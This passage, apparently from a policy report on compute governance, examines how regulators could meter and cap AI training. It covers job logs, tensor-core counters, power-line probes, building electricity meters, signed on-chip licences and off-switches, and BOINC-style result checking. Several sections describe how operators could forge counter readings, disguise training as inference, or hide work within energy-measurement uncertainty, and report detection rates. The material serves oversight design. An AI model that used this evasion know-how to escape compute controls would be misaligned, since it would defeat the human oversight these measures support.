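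Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide whose computation it was. Epoch AI leaves chips out of OpenAI's total when Microsoft uses them to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, but counts chips as Anthropic's when Amazon or Google does the same with Anthropic's models. It treats them differently because Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the computing, while OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI says the choice could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%. Under a permit scheme that followed the same principle, two companies could move the obligation from one to the other by rewriting their contract, without any change to the hardware.

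Epoch AI avoids one kind of double counting by subtracting the chips that Google rents to Anthropic from those available to Google DeepMind. A regulator could use estimates like these to question a developer that declared half of its real capacity. But if OpenAI understated its capacity by a fifth, the declared figure would still fall within Epoch AI's estimated range.

### One person, one share

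When credits go to individuals, the issuer has to make sure that nobody collects more than one share. Someone could cheat by opening several accounts or by controlling accounts that belong to other real people.

Government identity documents are good at establishing a name, an age and a nationality, but less good at showing that someone hasn't already enrolled under another document. A person with two nationalities can hold two valid passports and claim a worldwide benefit twice. A national scheme could use tax numbers or a population register, and would need to close accounts when people die. Criminals can still claim with stolen details. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud, some of it with stolen identities, took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official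 proof of identity, so a worldwide scheme that required such proof would exclude many of the poorest.

Proof-of-personhood systems try to establish only that an account belongs to a human being who has no other account. Altman co-founded the company behind one of them, World, which scans people's irises. Each new iris has to be checked against all the others, so enrolling 8 billion people means comparing about 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs. If the system wrongly matched one pair in a trillion, it would produce 32 million false matches, and each could deprive an honest person of their share unless somebody reviewed the case.

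Neither system stops people from lending or selling their accounts. An iris scan shows who enrolled, but not who has the password a year later. The issuer could ask for a new scan before each payment. That would make the trade less convenient, but a buyer could still pay the original person to turn up. If holders may sell this year's credits, lending or selling an account does little extra damage in the first year. The main reason to buy an account is to get around a ban on selling future shares, since the buyer collects the credits every year.

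How much checking is worthwhile depends on the value of the share. Each share in an equal split of the world's AI chips would be worth $32 a year, as calculated earlier, so a $5 annual check would use up nearly a sixth of it. Few people would go to much trouble to steal one share, but a fraudster with 100,000 fake accounts would collect $3.2 million a year.

### When records become surveillance

A system that identifies whose computation it was also creates a record of who has been computing. That record may be harmless if the retired teacher gives her GPU-hours to a cancer laboratory, but it reveals her politics if she gives them to a political campaign. A sudden rise in a company's use could tip off competitors that it is training a new model, and a scientist working on an unpopular subject might avoid a machine whose records officials can read. People also use AI models to write, so records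 of that use are partly records of speech.

One reply is to set a high threshold. Heim and colleagues would concentrate on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which leaves out nearly every academic and private user. The provider still has to count smaller customers' hours to know when they cross the threshold, but it already does this for billing and could keep those figures private. A high threshold works for permits but not for a citizens' share, where everyone has a small account and the issuer needs a record of each.

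Heim and colleagues also argue that providers can establish how much computing a customer did, and whether it was training or inference, from technical and billing data they mostly already have, without reading the customer's code, training data or conversations. That removes the worst danger to privacy, but such metadata can still reveal a lot. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telephone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, and when, partly because the records allowed very precise conclusions about people's private lives.

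The issuer could also divide the records between two custodians. A registrar would check the teacher's identity and give her a number. The ledger keeper would see the number and the GPU-hours, but not her name, and an auditor would need a court order to match them. This would protect her from a curious employee or the theft of one database, but less from a government that can order both custodians to hand over their records. It would do little for large AI companies, because so few customers use millions of GPU-hours that the amount alone may identify them. Anonymous spending would protect customers better, but nobody could then keep a running total for each one.

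## Metering from outside the chip: job logs, counters and electricity

Before anyone can debit a credit, the operator has to measure the job. Operators already have a log of the chips each job reserved, readings from sensors on the chips, and a meter on the building's electricity supply. The log and the sensor readings pass through software that the operator controls, but someone else can own the electricity meter.

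### From the job log to the invoice

The cancer laboratory's 310 GPU-hours could come from eight GPUs running for 38 hours and 45 minutes. Many supercomputing centres would record this job with Slurm, an open-source scheduler. Slurm adds a database entry listing the user, the account to charge, the start and end times, and the GPUs, processor cores and memory the job reserved.

Slurm can also turn the reservation into a charge, by default by adding up the amounts of each resource multiplied by weights the centre sets. If a GPU counts as 1 and a processor core as 0.05, a job with eight GPUs and 64 cores is charged 11.2 units an hour, or 434 in all. The centre can instead charge only for the resource with the largest weighted amount, as Delta does, and the same job is then charged 310. An auditor should therefore work from the reserved GPUs and the times, and ignore the billing total. When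 a job fails and goes back into the queue, Slurm's standard report shows only the latest attempt unless the auditor asks for all of them.

A cloud provider's meter is simpler. It records which type of machine a customer rented and when the machine started and stopped. At the end of the month, a billing program adds up the hours, multiplies them by a price and subtracts any discount. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill for on-demand machines in units from a second to an hour, and for reserved machines in days or months. No major provider publishes its exact procedure.

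| Record | What it contains | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Chips reserved, account, start and end times | The centre's administrators |
| Cloud meter | Machine type, customer, start and stop times | The cloud provider |
| Monthly total | Hours for each customer and machine type | The cloud provider or a reseller |
| Invoice | Hours times price, minus discounts | The seller, or both sides by agreement |

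Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the billing data. That protects the provider, but it doesn't stop the provider from altering the data it gives a regulator.

Even an honest log doesn't record utilisation, so 310 GPU-hours on H100s could mean anything from zero to 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

### What "GPU utilisation" means

Operators can also monitor the chips as they run. Standard monitoring tools display "GPU utilisation", which is the percentage of time the chip was running any program, rather than the share of peak arithmetic that utilisation has meant so far. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory therefore still counts as busy.

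Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, compared the two measures in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. They varied the batch size, the number of text samples the model processes at once. At a batch size of one, the Nvidia chips ran at less than 1% of their peak arithmetic rate, but the monitoring tool showed 40 to 55%. On AMD's MI210, the tool showed 100% at every batch size, while the actual share of the peak rate rose from 1.2% to 44.3%. A meter that multiplied the tool's reading by the MI210's peak rate would have overstated the computation done in the smallest jobs more than 80-fold.

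### Counting tensor-core activity

Nvidia's chips also have a counter for the tensor cores, the circuits that do nearly all the multiplication in AI. It measures the share of clock cycles in which they are active. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, turn this into an estimate of utilisation in the stricter sense:

utilisation ≈ *A* × *f* / *f*<sub>max</sub>,

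where *A* is the active share of cycles, *f* the chip's clock speed and *f*<sub>max</sub> the highest speed at which its tensor cores run. The clock matters because a chip slows down when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. If an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 1,464 MHz instead of the maximum 1,830, utilisation is 40%. Multiplying by the peak rate of 989 teraFLOP/s gives 396.

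The researchers, who work at Nvidia, tested the formula on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, each repeated for five minutes. For 16-bit arithmetic on the H100, the estimate differed from the true utilisation by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Most of the error came from padding. The chip cuts a matrix into tiles of fixed size, fills any gaps with zeros and multiplies the zeros too. Correcting for this reduced the error to 0.06 points but required a separate profiling run for each multiplication.

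Real training jobs were harder to measure. Pedersen and colleagues compared the counter with the utilisation reported by the training software for 608 jobs, which ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, which is large relative to the average utilisation of about 25%. Part of the difference arose because the software calculates FLOP from a formula that was wrong for 82 of the jobs. For one of these, which ran on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation, the counter gave 26% and the corrected formula gave 18%. Excluding the 82 jobs raised the correlation between the two measures from 0.53 to 0.78.

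In another case, the software reported 26% and the counter 34%. The software's formula had left out arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%. The European Commission excludes this repeated arithmetic from training compute, so a developer can't report the counter's total to the Commission without adjusting it.

The two measures agreed more closely for large jobs, which are the main concern for a cap. In every group of jobs with 768 or more chips, the average difference was below 5 points. In a later training run on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, the two measures agreed to within 1 point on average.

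However, the tensor-core counter doesn't record the number format. If an operator ran 8-bit work and declared it as 16-bit, the regulator would count only half the operations performed, even though every reading was genuine.

The readings may not be genuine either. Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that software under the operator's control reads the counters. An operator could invent the numbers or replay the readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers existing counters the weakest basis for an on-chip meter because Nvidia designed them for debugging. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking measurements inside a protected part of the chip.

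### What cloud providers can already tell

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to use existing data to establish how much computation a customer did (compute accounting) and what kind it was (workload classification).

To account for a customer's computation, a provider can apply the hardware method described earlier to its billing records, using an assumed utilisation. If it also collects counter readings, it can use measured utilisation instead. Either way, the result is an upper limit on the computation used for any single model, because the customer may have divided the total among several jobs.

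Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out from other workloads because each run keeps tens of thousands of chips fairly evenly busy for weeks. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send little to the internet. Inference looks different because only training requires chips to share what they learn from each batch of data, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that providers often already collect the kind of data needed to tell workloads apart, to keep their machines running well.

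Ansari rates billing records as ready for use by regulators, but says they don't cover companies that run their own chips. The evidence for classifying jobs from technical records was weaker. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains such records from more than 3,000 jobs. Ansari describes this as accuracy "in identifying AI training", but the classifiers had to distinguish between ten model architectures, not between training and inference.

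Heim and colleagues point out that in most of these studies, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few types of machine, and nobody was trying to hide anything. They add that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether standard GPU readings can distinguish training from other work, which matters for a cap on training. They recorded nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

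Those rates would still produce many false alarms if hidden training were rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training. If the same rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag 303 other jobs, so about three in four alarms would be false. The provider could raise the alarm threshold and miss more training, or treat each alarm as a reason to ask the customer about the job.

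Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier to catch it. In the last round, the evader had studied the previous round's classifier. After retraining on similar disguises, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of disguises it hadn't seen. When training was spread over several GPUs, its detection rate was at least 99.6% for every disguise, though the largest test used only eight GPUs. All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings.

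### Measurements the operator can't rewrite

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, which let them monitor it without relying on the operator's software. The probe took 10 million readings a second, and five seconds of readings were enough to classify the work as training, inference or something other than AI with 97% accuracy. The test covered 17 language models and 25 other programs.

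The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during parameter updates raised this to at least 98%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from the same type of chip, including some of training hidden inside declared inference.

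Putting a probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment and probably a permanent inspector in the building. A single meter on the building's electricity supply would be easier to install, and large training runs show up in its readings too. The chips compute together, then pause together to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, power use across the data centre fluctuated by tens of megawatts.

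*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so an ordinary meter that stores one every half hour is too slow. On simulated data, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings cut the rate to 0.1% per run.

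The best disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well, and at worst more than tripled it. In April 2026, Ansari still knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, so these figures fill a gap. But the researchers have not yet tested the detector on a real data centre, and it would also react to any other work with a similar rhythm.

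### From kilowatt-hours to FLOP

Recognising training doesn't tell a regulator how many permits the company should have retired. To estimate the amount of computation from electricity, an auditor can calculate

*C* = (*E* − *E*<sub>0</sub>) / *r*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *E* the metered energy, *E*<sub>0</sub> the energy used for cooling and other overheads, and *r* the energy per operation. The difficulty is *r*, which depends on what the chip is doing.

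In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy used per operation on an A100, the chip that preceded the H100. In 16-bit arithmetic, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy because fewer transistors switch. Across all the number formats they tested, the range was 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules.

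| What the auditor knows | Operations per kilowatt-hour on an A100 |
|---|---|
| The work was 16-bit | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Nothing about the format | 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

Two workloads could therefore produce the same reading even if one performed 25 times as many operations as the other. These figures are for a chip doing large multiplications without a break, and a chip waiting for memory uses much more energy per operation. When Enskat and Wiesner raised the batch size from 1 to 128, the arithmetic rate on their six GPUs rose 36- to 72-fold, while power at most doubled.

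Predictions of a chip's power from its utilisation had an average error of between 3.5 and 13.7%, depending on the chip. An auditor has to estimate utilisation from power, which is harder. The prediction error was smallest for Nvidia's L4, but only because its power barely changes. The L4 drew 63 watts at 0.5% utilisation and 70 watts at 22.3%, so an error of one watt would change the estimated utilisation by about 3 percentage points.

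A dishonest operator can exploit this uncertainty, because the auditor has to accept any reading that the declared work could have produced. If the declared work uses less energy than the auditor allows for, the operator can use the difference for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that drew the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work added. The hidden work reached 41% of what the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. Their theoretical upper limit is 116%. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

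Further checks could shrink that limit to 5.9%. The auditor would have to rerun the declared work to measure its energy use, know the chip's clock speed, and rule out that the chip started cold. The auditor would also have to assume that any hidden work used as much energy per operation as the two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured. Rerunning the work helps very little without the clock speed, and the researchers know of no ready-to-use method for an outsider to check that speed.

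### The 10,000 chips

These methods can be applied to the company from the earlier example, which declares 10,000 H100s and a 30-day training run on 6,000 of them at 40% utilisation, or 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It holds permits for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Suppose the declaration is true and the other 4,000 chips were idle.

The job log would record 4.3 million GPU-hours, enough for 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at full speed. A reasonable allowance for error in the tensor-core counters is 5 points either way for a job this large. The electricity estimate has to apply Kimpson and colleagues' result for a single A100 to a whole building of H100s, although they tested neither the H100 nor a whole building. At the company's average utilisation of 24%, their formula gives a limit on hidden work of about 77% of capacity.

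| Evidence | Range in FLOP | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 0 to 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Job log | 0 to 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Counters, 16-bit work | 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Counters, 16-bit or 8-bit work | 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Electricity and the declared format | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
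| Electricity with all the further checks | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The first two rows assume 16-bit work, and the electricity rows assume that the auditor has already confirmed the declared run by rerunning samples. Only two of the ranges lie entirely below 10<sup>25</sup>, which would show that the company stayed within its permits. One depends on the operator not having forged the counter readings from all 10,000 chips, and the other depends on a clock speed that the auditor can't yet observe.

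The electricity meter is more useful for testing the counter readings than for replacing them. Suppose a busy chip draws 600 watts on average and an idle one 100. If 4,000 of the company's chips were idle, as the counters indicate, all its chips together would use 2.9 million kilowatt-hours in the month. If the company had forged those readings and trained a second model on the 4,000 chips, the total would be 4.3 million. An auditor who knew only that cooling and other overheads add between 20 and 40% would expect the building to use at most 4.0 million kilowatt-hours, and would find at least 5.2 million. But a second run on only 500 chips would raise the total by about 6%, well within the uncertainty about overheads.

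## Metering inside the chip: signed licences and allowances

A meter inside the chip could record computation and also stop the chip when the holder's allowance ran out. The 500 hidden chips that the electricity meter missed would then need their own allowances, as would the chips in a building that the company never declared.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* takes the three parts of such a system from a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The first is a licence, a digital file that allows a chip to do a stated amount of work and is unrelated to the export licences described earlier. The second is a meter on the chip that tracks the work by counting arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy or time. The third is a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out, and it could shut off the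 whole chip or a single function. In the RAND scheme, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance.

### One licence from signature to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a design for a signed-licence scheme that a chip maker could add by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The issuer writes a file containing the chip's ID number, an allowance and a licence number. It signs the file with its secret key and sends it to the operator, who loads it onto the chip.

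Before accepting the licence, the chip checks that the signature matches the issuer's public key, which is stored in the firmware. It checks that the ID in the licence is its own, since otherwise one licence could unlock thousands of chips. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used. The chip then records the number permanently, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down, and the chip halts at zero until it gets another licence.

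Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, and his example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> of them. At the H100's top tensor-core speed of 1,830 MHz, that lasts 152 hours, or a little over six days. Like GPU-hours, clock cycles include idle time. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because he wanted only to switch chips on or off, not to control their use more finely.

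Counting clock cycles causes trouble when the cap is in FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so one licence covers up to 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. To ensure that the company with permits for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP stays within them, the issuer can sign only about 18,500 licences, or 2.8 million GPU-hours. But the company's declared run, at 40% utilisation, needs 4.3 million GPU-hours, so its chips would stop about two thirds of the way through this lawful run. If the issuer also had to allow for 8-bit work, the chips would stop after a third. A meter that counted actual operations would avoid this, but clock cycles are easier to track and harder to tamper with.

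### Old licences and chips without a network

If the chip didn't check licence numbers, an operator could load the same file every six days for ever. The check works only if nobody can reset the chip's record of used numbers to an earlier state. One solution is to store the record in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not restore. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If a chip has 100 left, burns one for each licence and has to run for five years, each licence must last at least 18 days.

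The alternative is a nonce, a random number that the chip uses only once. The chip generates the nonce, the operator sends it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a licence valid only for that nonce. An old licence fails because its nonce no longer matches the chip's current one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes nonces of 128 bits. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

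Neither method needs a permanent connection. The operator of an isolated data centre can collect the chips' ID numbers or nonces, email them from another computer and carry the licences back in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also suggests delivering licences on physical media.

The two methods differ in how easily an operator can stockpile licences. An issuer can sign numbered licences months ahead. This would keep a remote site running through a long outage, but it would also let a company that expected a freeze on AI development stockpile a year's worth. Petrie suggests that, before signing more, the issuer could demand an attestation that the chip has used its old licences. Stockpiling is harder with nonces, because the issuer can't sign a licence until the chip has requested it.

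### Three places to put the meter

Ansari sorts the proposals for on-chip meters into three designs.

| Design | Where the control sits | Extra hardware | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of small circuits across the chip | About 0.5% of an H100 for 10,000 blocks | No single boundary to protect |
| Guarantee processor | One extra processor, in a sealed enclosure with the chip | A processor and an enclosure, at unknown cost | One point of failure |
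| Existing counters | Circuits already on the chip | Little | Firmware can reach them |

The security blocks come from Petrie's 2025 paper, and each controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data. Each block has its own nonce and allowance, and disables its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. To run the chip without licences, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one flaw wouldn't unlock the whole chip.

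The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. Petrie estimates that a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this budget is tight, because smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to protect similar checks. Size is unlikely to be the obstacle, though, since blocks four times as large would use only about 2% of the chip's transistors.

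The blocks would work better as an off-switch than as a meter. Each block counts only the operations it controls, so a block on a data switch counts the switch's operations, not the chip's multiplications. An issuer of FLOP credits would need to convert one count into the other, and the conversion rate would vary with the program.

The second design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect data and instructions passing in both directions. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip.

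Guarantee processors can exchange signed messages, so they could add up the work of thousands of chips and certify that a training run used less than a given number of FLOP, without the company having to reveal the exact figure. A combined total suits a compute account much better than thousands of separate allowances, some of which would run out while others went unused.

Ansari says nobody has published how much this arrangement would slow the chip down. The financial cost is also unknown. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess that buyers would accept an increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

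Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. That division seems sensible because the two settings need different levels of protection against tampering. Chip security usually protects an owner's data from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker and has physical access to the chip. A company that fears prosecution will avoid tampering that leaves visible damage, but a government that has decided to abandon a treaty may not care whether the damage is seen.

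The protection doesn't have to be perfect in either case. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a method that takes weeks of laboratory work to unlock one chip wouldn't help an attacker much. Ansari proposes that cheating should cost companies more than complying, and that tampering by a government should leave evidence that inspectors can find. He worries more about a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

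### How close the hardware is

Ansari rates on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", the third of his four readiness levels. This level covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading chip companies could develop the necessary security in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari cites a further 4 years for wide deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total by allowing 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. On their figures, if chip makers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

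There has been some progress on parts of the system. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, though it is a monitor rather than a licensing system. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, names Tamper Sec and Earendil as suppliers of current hardware security. The post takes about a year off CNAS's estimate, with little confidence.

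Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips don't have remote off-switches and shouldn't. The monitoring software that Nvidia announced that December is optional and collects readings without controlling the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, a much smaller demand than a meter and a licence.

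### Intel's paid activation

Intel has sold a product with two of the three parts, a licence and a meter. Under its On Demand service, customers who had bought certain server processors could later activate extra features on them, through either a one-time activation or a pay-per-use plan. The Linux kernel documentation describes an activation file that the processor authenticates before it turns on a feature, and a "meter certificate" that software can read from the processor.

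The service activated only additional circuits for particular jobs, so a customer who bought none of them still had a working processor.

Even so, customers complained that the service made them pay twice for circuits already inside a processor they owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel archived the supporting code on 10 November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, TechSpot reports. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Intel has apparently abandoned the service, although Ansari was still citing it as commercially viable in April 2026. It remains an engineering precedent, but buyers who resented a charge for optional features are unlikely to welcome a licence for the entire chip unless the law requires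 one.

### Chips already sold

Metering built into new hardware would not cover the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that the world already had in January 2026. Petrie's firmware design is meant for existing chips. He estimated that a chip maker could build a basic version in three months and a robust one in six, and could begin deployment within a year. The design requires a chip that rejects altered or outdated firmware and has some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 meets both requirements.

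The owner also has to install the update. Petrie would require this by law where possible, and otherwise make it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. These incentives would work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but a company planning a secret training run could keep the old firmware.

Another option is to add hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which handles traffic between machines, with one that contains a guarantee processor. The processor would have access to the data that chips on different machines exchange during a training run. An attacker could separate an added card from the chip more easily than a circuit built into the chip, so the machine would still need an enclosure.

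Waiting for the old chips to become obsolete would help a regulator only if the cap rose with the size of frontier training runs. If the cap stays at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the chips that existed in January 2026 could, in principle, do about 1,500 training runs of that size in a month at 40% utilisation. They will keep that ability until they wear out, so for years a licensing scheme would have to rely on logs and electricity meters for the older chips.

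### When lawful work stops

The chips in a large training run work in step, so one chip without a licence can hold up all the others. Petrie's security blocks make interruptions more likely, because 6,000 chips would contain 60 million of them and a fault in any one could spoil the computation. If one block in a billion failed each day, the run would be interrupted about every 17 days. That would be tolerable, since Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. At one block in a million, there would be 60 failures a day.

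Network outages are easier to plan for. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. But under both of his designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. If a storm cut off both the electricity and the network, a data centre with a reserve of numbered licences could restart as soon as power returned, but one that used nonces would have to wait until somebody had carried the nonces out and the licences back in. With 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each, it would need 100 million licences, whose signatures, at 64 bytes each, would take up 6.4 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

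Longer licences make outages less harmful but weaken the issuer's control. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes licensing training or inference in small amounts, so that the issuer could turn off a model by withholding the next licence. If licences lasted ten minutes, any outage of the issuer's computers longer than that would stop every chip in the scheme. A company with a six-day licence, however, could keep training a dangerous model for up to six days after the issuer decided to stop it.

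### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who steals the issuer's secret key can create unlimited licences, and anyone who destroys every copy can disable every chip in the scheme. Petrie would keep the key in specialised secure hardware, with encrypted backups in several places, and use different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys matter because his 2025 design builds the matching public key into the circuits, so a chip can't switch to a new key after a theft.

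Several parties could also share the power to sign. If *k* of *n* parties have to sign each licence, any *k* of them can issue any licence they like, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With two signatures needed out of three, it takes two parties to do either. If all five members of a group had to sign, a thief with one key couldn't issue licences, but a single member could shut down everyone's chips. Petrie mentions two thirds as a possible requirement.

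Petrie and colleagues would let the people setting up a FlexHEG system decide who controls its rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. The processors could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if the owner didn't install it, so whoever approves updates could change the rules on chips already in use. Ansari considers shared control over training runs speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when one signatory doesn't respond. He also expects countries that import chips to reject an off-switch that the few chip-producing countries control.

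Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a worldwide system could be abused. They would require several major states to approve every rule, which would make it harder for one government to use the system against its rivals. Alternatively, the guarantee processors could measure and certify computation without being able to stop it. Governments would then gain no new power to shut down chips, but they would have to punish violations afterwards. A country that can make its own chips could leave either arrangement by producing chips without the processors.

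The chip maker would have some control no matter who signed the licences. Petrie thinks the company could distribute licences from its servers but shouldn't decide who gets them, because it has commercial reasons not to turn customers away. The chip maker also has its own key for signing firmware. In Petrie's firmware design, anyone with that key could approve a version without the meter, so the regulator would have to trust the chip maker's security as well as its own.

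## Proving that claimed computation was performed

Until chips carry meters their owners can't alter, an operator that earns credits or money for computing can claim work it never did. Volunteer computing projects, which run scientific jobs on people's home computers, have faced this problem for more than twenty years.

### How BOINC grants credit

Most of these projects use BOINC, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley. It sends jobs to volunteers' machines and grants the volunteers "credit", an estimate of the FLOP they performed. Volunteers mostly can't spend credit, but they compete for it on public leaderboards, which gives them a reason to cheat. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 participating devices, all anonymous and untrusted.

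A volunteer computing project grants credit only for results it has validated. It typically sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the results if they agree. If they differ, it sends the job to a third computer, and so on until enough results match or the project gives up. Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars, compared results in groups of three in its first year and in groups of two after that, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013).

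Running every job twice uses half the available computing capacity for duplicates. BOINC therefore counts how many correct results in a row each computer has returned with each version of a program. Once the count passes a threshold, BOINC duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. This reduces the total computation from twice what is needed to run each job once to only slightly more than that amount.

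Matching answers don't always show that anybody did the work. If a project tests large numbers to see whether they are prime, the answer is nearly always no, so a cheat who always answers no will usually match an honest volunteer. The project can prevent this by having the program also return some intermediate values from the calculation, which a cheat can't guess.

BOINC also has to set the credit for each job. If the jobs vary unpredictably, it multiplies the running time by the hardware's peak rate, then scales the result to match the most efficient version of the program. A volunteer therefore can't earn more by running the same job slowly.

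### Invented machines

io.net rents out GPUs owned by many independent suppliers, and it has rewarded suppliers for making them available. In April 2024 its chief executive said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to collect rewards, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. When a network pays for availability, a supplier can claim rewards using only software that reports a GPU that doesn't exist. Checking the results of jobs would not catch a fake GPU that is never assigned a job.

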